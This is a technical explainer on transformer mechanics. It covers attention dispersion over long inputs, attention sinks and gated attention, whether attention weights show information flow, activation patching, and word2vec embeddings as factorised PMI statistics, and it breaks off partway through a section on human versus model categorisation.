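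A head could avoid dispersion by increasing its lead as the text grows, but query and key vectors of limited length can produce only limited scores. Chen and colleagues derived a cap on any one key's weight from cosines. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) gives the cap as e^(2B)/n for n keys with scores between −B and B. For B = 5 this is about 22,000/n, which rules out a sharp lookup among 100,000 keys. For B = 20 the cap would matter only for texts far longer than any model reads, so we can't predict from the bound alone when a real head will fail.

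### Dispersion in a trained model

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the effect directly. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model reads a collection of documents and outputs the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. At layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit, they split the attention output into the part from the correct document and the part from all the others. The table shows results for MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

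| Documents | Size of the correct document's part relative to the whole output | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The total size of the layer's output to the residual stream fell by only about 36%, but that output now came almost entirely from irrelevant documents.

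Dispersion with a fixed lead explains only part of the decline. With 20 times as many documents, the ratio of the correct document's attention to the rest should fall by a factor of about 20, but it fell by a factor of about 350. Gollapudi and colleagues found that the correct document's own score also dropped. Tokens in one document could not attend to other documents, so the document's keys did not change as the collection grew. The query must have changed, probably because earlier layers had also passed on diluted information.

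The task also became harder, since the larger collections contained more documents that nearly answered each question. A conventional retriever, which ranks documents by comparing one vector per document with a vector for the question, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, but without its attention weights we cannot tell how much of that drop was due to dispersion.

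Some heads still found the right document after the model could no longer name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one layer-19 head ranked the right document first for 33% of questions. This figure is uncertain because the paper's main results table lists nearly 100% for the same measure.

### Keeping the lookup sharp

One remedy is to multiply all scores by s log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a learned constant. If the right document originally leads by Δ, its lead becomes sΔ log N, and its weight is roughly

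1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

This no longer falls towards zero as N grows, provided sΔ is at least 1. Another remedy is to limit the number of competitors. The model uses its scores at layer 16 to select 256 documents, and later layers attend only to those.

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested a learned attention sink, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator so that a head with no good match can give less weight to every document. But a larger denominator can only lower the right document's weight, so a sink does not restore a lookup. The table compares the remedies on 10,000 documents. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several articles.

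| Model | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| with a sink | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| with log N scaling | 16.5% | 56.8% |
| with 256 selected documents | 18.8% | 78.5% |
| with scaling and selection | 20.5% | 72.5% |
| conventional retriever | 20.2% | 79.5% |

The paper's text gives slightly different values for some of these, such as 17.8% for scaling on MS MARCO. With either set of values, the two methods that counter dispersion close most of the gap to the conventional retriever, which supports the diagnosis. On LIMIT, a test made of short biographies, scaling and selection together reached 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the conventional retriever.

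On MS MARCO, the right document received only about 2% of the layer's attention weight even with scaling, and 0.2% without it. A model can therefore sometimes find the right answer in an output that is mostly an average of irrelevant documents.

Replacing softmax with an entmax rule removes the dependence on n more directly, because weak keys can get a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if k keys share a score far enough above the rest, each keeps a weight of about 1/k at any length. The long-input results of Santos and colleagues fit this, but they come from small models. Entmax rules also don't help a key whose lead is too small.

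### Why a theory of attention needs both

Theorists who study what transformers can compute often simplify attention by assuming that each head either reads exactly one position (hard attention) or averages all earlier positions equally (uniform attention). Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

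The majority task asks whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros. An averaging head can solve it easily. If ones have the value +1 and zeros −1, the sign of the average is the answer. A head that reads one position gets only one bit, so the three theories based on hard attention predict that majority is hard for transformers. Small transformers learned it anyway, and some trained on strings of up to 32 bits still solved it on strings of 256.

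C-RASP, a theory based on uniform attention, correctly predicts success on the majority task. But it predicts failure on the induction task, because the weights in a uniform average cannot depend on the current token. Small transformers learned that task too, and 5 of the 27 architectures tested solved it at eight times the training length. Chained lookups were much harder. Models solved two in a row only on the shortest inputs, which had eight tokens, and never learned three.

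C-RASP still agreed with the learning results on 16 of 19 tasks, more than any other theory. It predicts failure on 12 of the tasks, and failures were common, so a theory can score well on such a comparison even if it omits an ability that transformers have.

Altabaa and colleagues isolated that ability in a separate retrieval experiment. Each input listed every possible b-bit key, paired with a value of +1 or −1, followed by one key as the query. The model had to return that key's value. Increasing b from 2 to 6 raised the number of items from 4 to 64. They tested a minimal model with one layer, one head and a width of b + 2, and a larger one with four layers, four heads per layer and a width of 256. They trained each model five times with softmax attention and five times with attention fixed to be uniform.

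Softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, at every size. With uniform attention, the larger model solved the task for 4 items and the minimal one reached 90%. Both fell to about 55% for 64 items, where guessing gives 50%.

Uniform attention combines the items without using the query, so its averages must preserve all 2^b values because the query could select any of them. Altabaa and colleagues proved that the required width grows roughly as 2^b for a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. A softmax head can use the query when it combines the items, so it needs a width of only b + 2.

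Their proof also shows that a lookup can succeed without hard attention. In their hand-built head for 64 items, the matching item gets about 42% of the weight. The query position gets another 42% but has a value of zero, and the other 63 items share the remaining 16%. Even if all 63 have the opposite value, they cannot change the sign of the output, so the head's weighted average always gives the right answer.

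Five pretrained language models, answering without intermediate reasoning, failed at the majority task with 128 items and at retrieving an item by its position in a list, although small transformers had learned both tasks. A large model can therefore be unable to do a lookup or average that its architecture allows, because its training did not teach it to do so reliably.

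## Do attention weights show where information flows?

In Altabaa and colleagues' hand-built lookup head, a position with a value of zero gets much of the attention weight but adds nothing to the output. Trained models also put large weights on positions that contribute almost nothing, so the weights can be a poor guide to what information a head passes on.

### A head with nothing to report

Suppose the other tokens in "the dog barked" hold no useful information for "barked", and a head gives all three tokens a score of −5. Each token still gets a third of the weight, however low that shared score is, and the head outputs the average of their values.

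The output can be close to zero only if the values cancel or if a position with a value near zero takes most of the weight. Add a fourth position with a score of 0 and a value of zero. It gets 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98% of the weight, and the three words share the remaining 2%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives the general bound:

|Σ_j a_j v_j| ≤ Σ_j a_j |v_j|

If most of the weight falls on short value vectors, the head adds little to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, short for "no operation".

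In most language models the first token serves this purpose. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while storing only the most recent keys and values. On a book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

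The collapse happens because deleting the sink shrinks the softmax denominator. If the sink holds 90% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by ten, so a head that was adding almost nothing then adds a vector roughly ten times as long.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their weight on average, using inputs of 64 tokens:

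| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros occur because Llama and Mistral models encode position only by rotating queries and keys. A repeated token therefore has the same hidden state at every position, and the first position no longer differs from the rest.

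In Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as they must be if the no-op account is right. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in BERT and in image models. The first token's keys are also short, so its high attention scores come from the keys' direction. Gu and colleagues found that these keys have unusually high cosine similarity with the queries of other tokens.

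### Competing explanations

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the rule that attention weights sum to 1. A head with no good match has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, a fixed entry that absorbs weight without contributing to the output. The two accounts are compatible. In a left-to-right model, the first token attends only to itself, so its hidden states depend on that token alone. If every text starts with the same marker, each head has the same key and value at that position in every text, apart from any rotation for position.

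Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and does not make the weights sum to 1. No sinks formed, which supports the sum-to-1 explanation. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a position with a zero key and a zero value, so every head can attend to a position that adds nothing to its output. According to the survey, this change cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. But a small model that Xiao and colleagues trained with it still depended on its first tokens, which complicates the explanation. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token to reach 18.01.

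Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks help a deep model. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the sink in this view as an implicit no-op that regulates how much information mixes across depth. This view explains why a no-op is useful, and the sum-to-1 rule explains why a head needs a sink to perform one, so both explanations can be true.

*BOS Summary* also reports a different view, that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a left-to-right model, the first token cannot hold information about later tokens, so this view better fits sinks at later positions, such as those on image patches. The weight on the first token can still carry information, because it depends on the query and determines how much total weight the other values receive.

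### Giving the head another way out

If heads use sinks to produce an empty output, a head with a different way to do so should need them less. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden state of the attending token. They compared several designs in models with 15 billion parameters:

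| Gate | Mean gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| on the output, one per component | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| on the output, one per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| on the output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| on the values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| on the output, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| on the output, never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

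The sink nearly disappeared when the gate could close for each head and each query, but barely changed when the gate could not close. This is the best evidence for the no-op account. The gate on the values also shrank massive activations, the extremely large components that usually accompany sinks, from 1,053 to 125. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate did not reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show that it fell by about a third.

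Removing the sink made little difference at lengths the models had trained on. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5. After the context window was extended further without retraining, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to such an extension, but offer no rigorous explanation.

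Gates make attention maps harder to read in one respect, because a head may put most of its weight on a relevant token and then suppress the result with a low gate value (0.12 on average).

It is not known whether gates still work at a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) presents a plan to test Kimi K3, whose advertised context window is that long, and specifies in advance which results would count as a success. The experiments so far use models with about a million parameters and contexts of at most 768 tokens.

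In these small models, the gate lowered the sink's share only from 31.6% to 26.1%. The difference is inconclusive because the ungated model's share varied widely across three training runs (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). The gates also stayed mostly open, with a mean of 0.69, so the experiment hardly tested them.

Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. Models that had to predict every token gave the first position 31.6% of their attention, compared with 4.9% for models trained only to answer a question at the end. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. But the results with sigmoid attention and gates show that the architecture matters too.

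### Weight times value

Each position adds its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to the output, so a position with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a value of norm 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times the length of 0.09 contributed by a weight of 0.9 on a value of norm 0.1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of each contribution to the residual stream:

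a_ij |W_O W_V x_j|

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, which also adds a bias to each value, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large weights to the separator tokens that mark the ends of passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators contribute little because their transformed vectors are short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

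BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through the values. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while word frequency had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). In a translation model, contribution lengths also matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

The length of a contribution is also an imperfect measure of information flow. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are both long but add up to zero. A long contribution carries no information about the current text if it is the same for every text, and later layers may not use a contribution at all, however long it is.

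### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many papers used coloured maps of attention weights to explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, a common design at the time. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a task that sorted baseball messages from hockey messages, it was about 0.1.

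They then kept the trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" left the estimated probability of a positive review at 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many inputs, but not for patients whom the network identified as diabetic from a few telling words in their medical notes.

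Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that the search chose weights separately for each input, without requiring that any trained network would produce them. They also showed that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights.

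As a fairer test, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending differently. These networks existed too, but their weights differed less from the originals than those from the unconstrained search. Wiegreffe and Pinter then took the weights from several sources and gave them to a simpler network that processed each word without its context:

| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes | F1, film reviews |
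|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most, so they contained information about which words mattered. But on a fourth task, detecting types of anaemia, the alternative weights worked equally well.

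A large weight does not prove that a word caused the prediction, as Jain and Wallace argued. But Wiegreffe and Pinter were also right that learned weights are not arbitrary, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. The review *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, none of which involved transformers.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suggest that a recurrent network mixes words before attention acts, so weight on the position of "waste" is not weight on that word alone. This observation does carry over to transformers, which mix tokens in every layer.

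### Activation patching

To find out what a position contributes to a prediction, researchers can copy its vector from one run of the model into another, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Take the prompt "Ann has a dog. The pet says", which a model continues with "woof", and a second prompt in which "cat" replaces "dog". This method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the "dog" prompt and save the residual stream at every position and layer.
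2. Run the "cat" prompt and record the probability of "woof".
3. Run the "cat" prompt again, replace one vector with the saved vector from the "dog" run, and record the new probability.

The effect of the patch is the share of the difference that it restores:

effect = (p_patched − p_cat) / (p_dog − p_cat)

If "woof" has a probability of 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, a patch that raises it to 0.86 has an effect of 0.95.

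Suppose the model has two layers. In the first, a head at "pet" copies the animal from the earlier sentence. In the second, a head at "says" copies it from "pet". Patching each position at each stage gives these effects:

| Position | Before layer 1 | Between the layers | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" / "cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "pet" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "says" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows information moving from "dog" to "pet" to "says". The attention weights at "says" would not show the first step, because "says" does not attend to "dog" or "cat" in either layer. In a model this small, we could find that step by checking what "pet" attends to. A large model has hundreds of heads and many possible chains, and the weights do not show which chains carry the information about the animal.

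The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model trained to return the bit stored at a given address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. The attention maps showed this lookup when the memory was small. When the memory was larger, the final query barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses, but patching showed the bit moving across the layers towards the output position. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 study that used patching to trace information in a language model from heads that detect a repeated token to heads that move a name to the output.

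A strong patching effect shows that a component is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that neither sufficiency nor necessity bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, if three heads all encode the animal and any one of them is enough to change the answer, patching one changes the answer but deleting one does not.

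### How well do attention maps predict causal effects?

Recent comparisons of attention maps with causal effects disagree. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer processed a sequence of numbers that describe an elliptic curve. Its heads correctly favoured positions with prime indices, but the individual weights were misleading. Position 31 had the largest patching effect but received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten with the largest effects. Position 13 ranked high on both measures.

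*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found closer agreement. Its models had one layer with concentrated attention and one with diffuse attention, and patching both layers restored no more than patching the concentrated one. But patching the skip connection restored 47% of the difference by itself, and this route doesn't appear in an attention map because it passes a token's own vector forward without attention.

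*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives a reason to expect attention weights to agree somewhat with the effects of deletion. In a model that describes images, the weight on a region scales that region's contribution, so deleting a heavily attended region should tend to have a larger effect. This holds if the value vectors are of similar length, which is not true of attention sinks.

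Comparing the attention maps of two runs can also mislead, because runs with nearly identical maps can still give different answers. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) copied whole hidden states from one run into another while holding all attention weights fixed, and 90% of the effect remained, so most of the difference travelled through the values and other routes.

### What low entropy can mean

Attention entropy depends only on the weights, so it has the same problem. Suppose two heads each give one position 97% of their weight and three others 1% each. Both have an entropy of 0.24 bits, which suggests precise retrieval. In the first head, the favoured position holds a needed name and its value has norm 5, so it contributes a vector of length 4.85. In the second, the favoured position is a sink whose value has norm 0.1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.097 and the head is idle.

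High entropy can also be misleading, because the output may still come mostly from one position. Equal weights on ten positions give an entropy of 3.3 bits, but if one value vector has norm 5 and the other nine have norm 0.1, the output is almost entirely the largest vector, scaled down.

This affects two earlier results. Ramsauer and colleagues classified BERT's heads by the smallest number of keys that together hold 90% of the attention weight, so a head that attends mainly to separators would be classed with one that retrieves a word. Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the lowest entropy, which may have included idle ones. Idle heads could help explain why Jamba did worse on GLUE with five low-entropy heads per layer than with none.

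Separating the sink from the other positions removes part of the ambiguity. If the sink has weight s, the entropy splits exactly into

H = H(s, 1 − s) + (1 − s) H_rest

where H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. A head with 90% of its weight on the sink has an entropy of 0.47 bits if the rest goes to one token, and 1.47 bits if it is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. H_rest is 0 in the first case and about 10 bits in the second, a much clearer difference. The split works only if we know which position is the sink, and finding that out requires the lengths of the values or a patching experiment.

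## In what sense are token embeddings compressed statistics of text?

If a token embedding compresses anything, the usual candidate is a table of how often words occur near each other. It does not compress the token's name. Researchers have worked out the exact table for word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013 to learn one vector per word from plain text.

### Pointwise mutual information

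Suppose we go through a small text, record which words occur close to each word, and end up with 100 pairs:

| Word | Near "the" | Near "dog" | Near "barked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| "dog" | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| "barked" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

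PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

"Dog" accounts for 30% of the pairs and "barked" for 20%, so chance alone would put them together in 6 pairs out of 100. They occur together in 10, which gives a PMI of log(10/6), or 0.51 with natural logarithms. The full table is:

| PMI | "the" | "dog" | "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| "barked" | 0 | 0.51 | −∞ |

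"The" occurs near every word exactly as often as chance predicts, so every PMI value in its row is zero. "Barked" never occurs near another "barked", so the PMI of that pair is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Averaging PMI over all 100 pairs gives the mutual information between a word and its context, which is about 0.1 bits here.

### What word2vec factorises

Word2vec never builds this table. It gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word (w) and one for when it is the context (c), and trains them to tell real pairs from fake ones. For every real pair in the text, it makes k fake pairs by combining the central word with randomly drawn contexts. This is negative sampling. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

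σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·c))

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this task. Let n be the number of times a pair really occurs and m the expected number of times it occurs as a fake. If #(w) and #(c) are the totals for the two words and |D| is the number of pairs in the text, then m = k·#(w)·#(c)/|D|. With x = w·c, the pair contributes

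n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x)

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives n σ(−x) = m σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = exp(x), the best value satisfies exp(x) = n/m, and therefore

w·c = log(n/m) = PMI(w, c) − log k

For "dog" and "barked" with k = 5, there are 10 real pairs and 30 expected fakes. The best dot product is log(10/30) = −1.10, which equals 0.51 − log 5. The model then gives the pair a 25% chance of being real, which matches the 10 real pairs out of an expected total of 40.

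If the rows of W are the word vectors and the rows of C are the context vectors, WCᵀ contains all their dot products. Word2vec therefore factorises the PMI matrix, shifted by log k, without computing that matrix. In practice, word2vec draws common words as negative samples somewhat less often than their frequency implies, which changes the P(c) term but not the argument.

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with enough dimensions. Even then, finite vectors cannot produce a dot product of −∞, which is the best value for two words that never occur together in the text. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) points out that this is true of most pairs of words in a finite text.

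### Fewer dimensions than words

For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of co-occurrence counts has 2.5 billion entries, one for each ordered pair. Storing a 768-component vector for each word takes 38 million numbers, or 77 million with the context vectors included. That is 65 or 33 times fewer, but the comparison overstates the compression because a sparse table would list only the pairs that occur.

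With so few dimensions, the dot products can't all reach their best values. A pair's influence on training grows with n and m, so word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. The dot products are therefore a lossy approximation of those best values, with distortion measured by the error in telling real pairs from fake ones.

Levy and Goldberg tested word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 and k = 5. It missed the best possible value of its objective by 39% with 100 dimensions and by 7% with 1,000. A closer fit does not guarantee more useful vectors. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a matrix with fewer dimensions, missed the optimum by about 95%, but its vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity. They did worse on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen".

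### Which directions training learns first

Many different approximations fit into 200 dimensions, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not tell us which one word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version. They approximated the training loss for small dot products, used the same vector for a word and its context, and gave every pair equal influence. Training then amounts to making WWᵀ as close as possible, in squared error, to the matrix

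M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

Like PMI, M is zero for pairs that occur as often as chance predicts. For "dog" and "barked" it is 0.5, close to their PMI of 0.51. But M always lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never occurs has an M of −2, while its PMI is −∞. Least-squares approximations of the PMI matrix work badly because most of their capacity goes to fitting pairs that hardly ever occur.

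The best solution in d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. If the vectors start out very small, training learns these directions one at a time. A direction with eigenvalue λ and initial size s takes a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

For s² = 0.001, this is 0.9 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 6.9 for an eigenvalue of 1. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

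Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The last column shows how well the vectors matched similarity scores on a standard word list:

| Source of the vectors | Analogies solved | Word similarity (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| direct factorisation of M | 66.3% | 0.755 |
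| PMI with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The three strongest directions correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The hundredth has no obvious theme, and its nearest words include "doctor", "bar" and "disc". Differences such as "went" minus "going" depend mostly on a few strong directions, and directions learned later can add more noise than signal, so compression can discard some information without making analogies worse. The theory covers only models with one vector per word, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for random starting vectors is not yet a rigorous proof.

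### What the length of a word vector measures

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* that the squared length of a word2vec vector tracks how much the word reveals about its neighbours. They measured this by KL(w), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the word's context probabilities P(c|w) from the corpus average P(c). KL(w) equals the word's average PMI over its own contexts. In the three-word table, it is 0 for "the", because seeing "the" doesn't change the probabilities of the words around it. It is 0.07 for "dog" and rises to 0.26 for "barked", because seeing "barked" makes "dog" considerably more likely.

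The link to length comes from the form of the model. In a perfectly trained word2vec, P(c|w) is proportional to exp(u_w·v_c) times the probability of drawing c as a fake, where u_w is the word vector and v_c the context vector. A word whose vector is close to the average vector ū predicts roughly the average contexts, and moving away from ū changes the prediction. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance:

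2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū)

Here G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, so distance counts for more along directions in which the contexts differ widely.

On a corpus of 17 million words, the plain squared length explained 83% of the variation in KL(w) among words that occurred more than 1,000 times. The full formula is a good approximation but not exact. With it, the slope should be 1, but Oyama and colleagues measured 1.38, or 0.91 when they replaced ū with the average vector of "the", "of" and "and".

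KL(w) is biased upward for rare words because a word that occurs only a few times has an unusual set of neighbours by chance. Rare words still had a high KL(w) after Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which destroys any real relation between neighbours. When they subtracted an estimate of this bias, the score for separating proper nouns from verbs by vector length rose from 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing.

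The same derivation applies to the last hidden state of a language model, with the predicted next token in place of the context. The relation held approximately for RoBERTa and Llama 2, though less clearly than for word2vec. This result concerns the vector that produces the prediction, not the input token embedding.

### From word counts to transformer weights

A transformer learns its token embeddings together with its other weights by predicting the next token. Theories of this kind of training also connect embeddings to corpus statistics. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) replaces the usual training objective with a similar one that can be solved exactly, and finds that words that can substitute for each other get the same vector. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes concepts as principal components of the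 training data's statistics.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for all the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training. The formulas combine three tables computed from the text:

- The bigram mapping B records how often one token directly follows another. "Red" has large entries for "ball" and "truck".
- The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, gives high values to tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. It links "happy" to "excited", but also to "sad".
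- The context mapping Φ records which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text. It links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

If training starts from very small weights and takes s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix is approximately sηB and the value matrix is approximately ½s(s − 1)η²ΦᵀBᵀ. The attention matrix combines all three mappings and grows with η⁴. After five steps with η = 0.005, the factors in front of these terms are 0.025 for the output, 0.00025 for the values and about 0.00000002 for attention. The model therefore learns which token follows which before it learns where to attend.

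The theorem guarantees the approximation only for a very short time, which is five steps for three layers, texts of 200 tokens and this learning rate. In practice the formulas stay accurate for much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, and the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the prediction error had fallen from 8.00, the level of random guessing, to 5.35. The model was still weak, about as uncertain as one choosing among 210 equally likely words.

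Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model, during its first 512 training steps. They compared the relations between tokens in its layers with the relations predicted from a large collection of web pages. Agreement was very strong at first in nearly every layer, then weakened, and the earlier layers weakened first. Corpus statistics thus describe a transformer's weights better early in training than later.

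The formulas also leave out compression. The theoretical model gives each token its own coordinate, so its vectors have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. A real model has to represent the same relations in far fewer dimensions, possibly through superposition, which gives features nearly orthogonal directions.

### Is an embedding table a code?

In information theory, a code has a length in bits and a decoder that recovers the original, exactly or within a stated error. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that researchers do not all agree on how to assess compression, but without a length and a decoder we cannot say how many bits a code saves or how much information it loses.

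An embedding table of real numbers has no definite length in bits until we choose how precisely to store them. A table of 50,000 vectors with 768 components each takes up 77 megabytes at 16 bits per number, but only 4.8 megabytes at one bit per number. The 77-megabyte figure reflects the number format rather than how much the model has learned about words.

Quantisation, which rounds each number to one of a few fixed values, gives the table a definite length. We can then measure how the rounding affects performance on a chosen task. *Text classification with word embedding regularization and soft similarity measure* (2020) reports Lam's finding that quantised word vectors need less storage and memory and also do better on analogies and word similarity, so at least those tests did not need the extra precision.

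In word2vec, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus log k, estimates their PMI. The two tables of vectors together can therefore serve as a lossy code for the PMI matrix, but not for the text, because many different texts have the same counts of neighbouring words. A transformer's token embeddings have no comparable decoder of their own, since the layers that use them were trained for prediction rather than to reproduce a table.

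### Do models compress more than people?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how language models and people group words. They digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well items fit a category, such as "robin" in "bird". The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Shani and colleagues then used token embeddings and hidden states from more than 40 models to group the items with k-means, a method that forms compact clusters.

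The clusters resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, token embeddings averaged about 0.45 and the best layer of each model about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. The older word2vec vectors did about as well as modern language models.

The models' embeddings reflected less well which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the embedding of "robin" should be closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". The rank correlation between human ratings and this closeness was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

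To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues adapted ideas from rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck. They gave each grouping C of the items X the score

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

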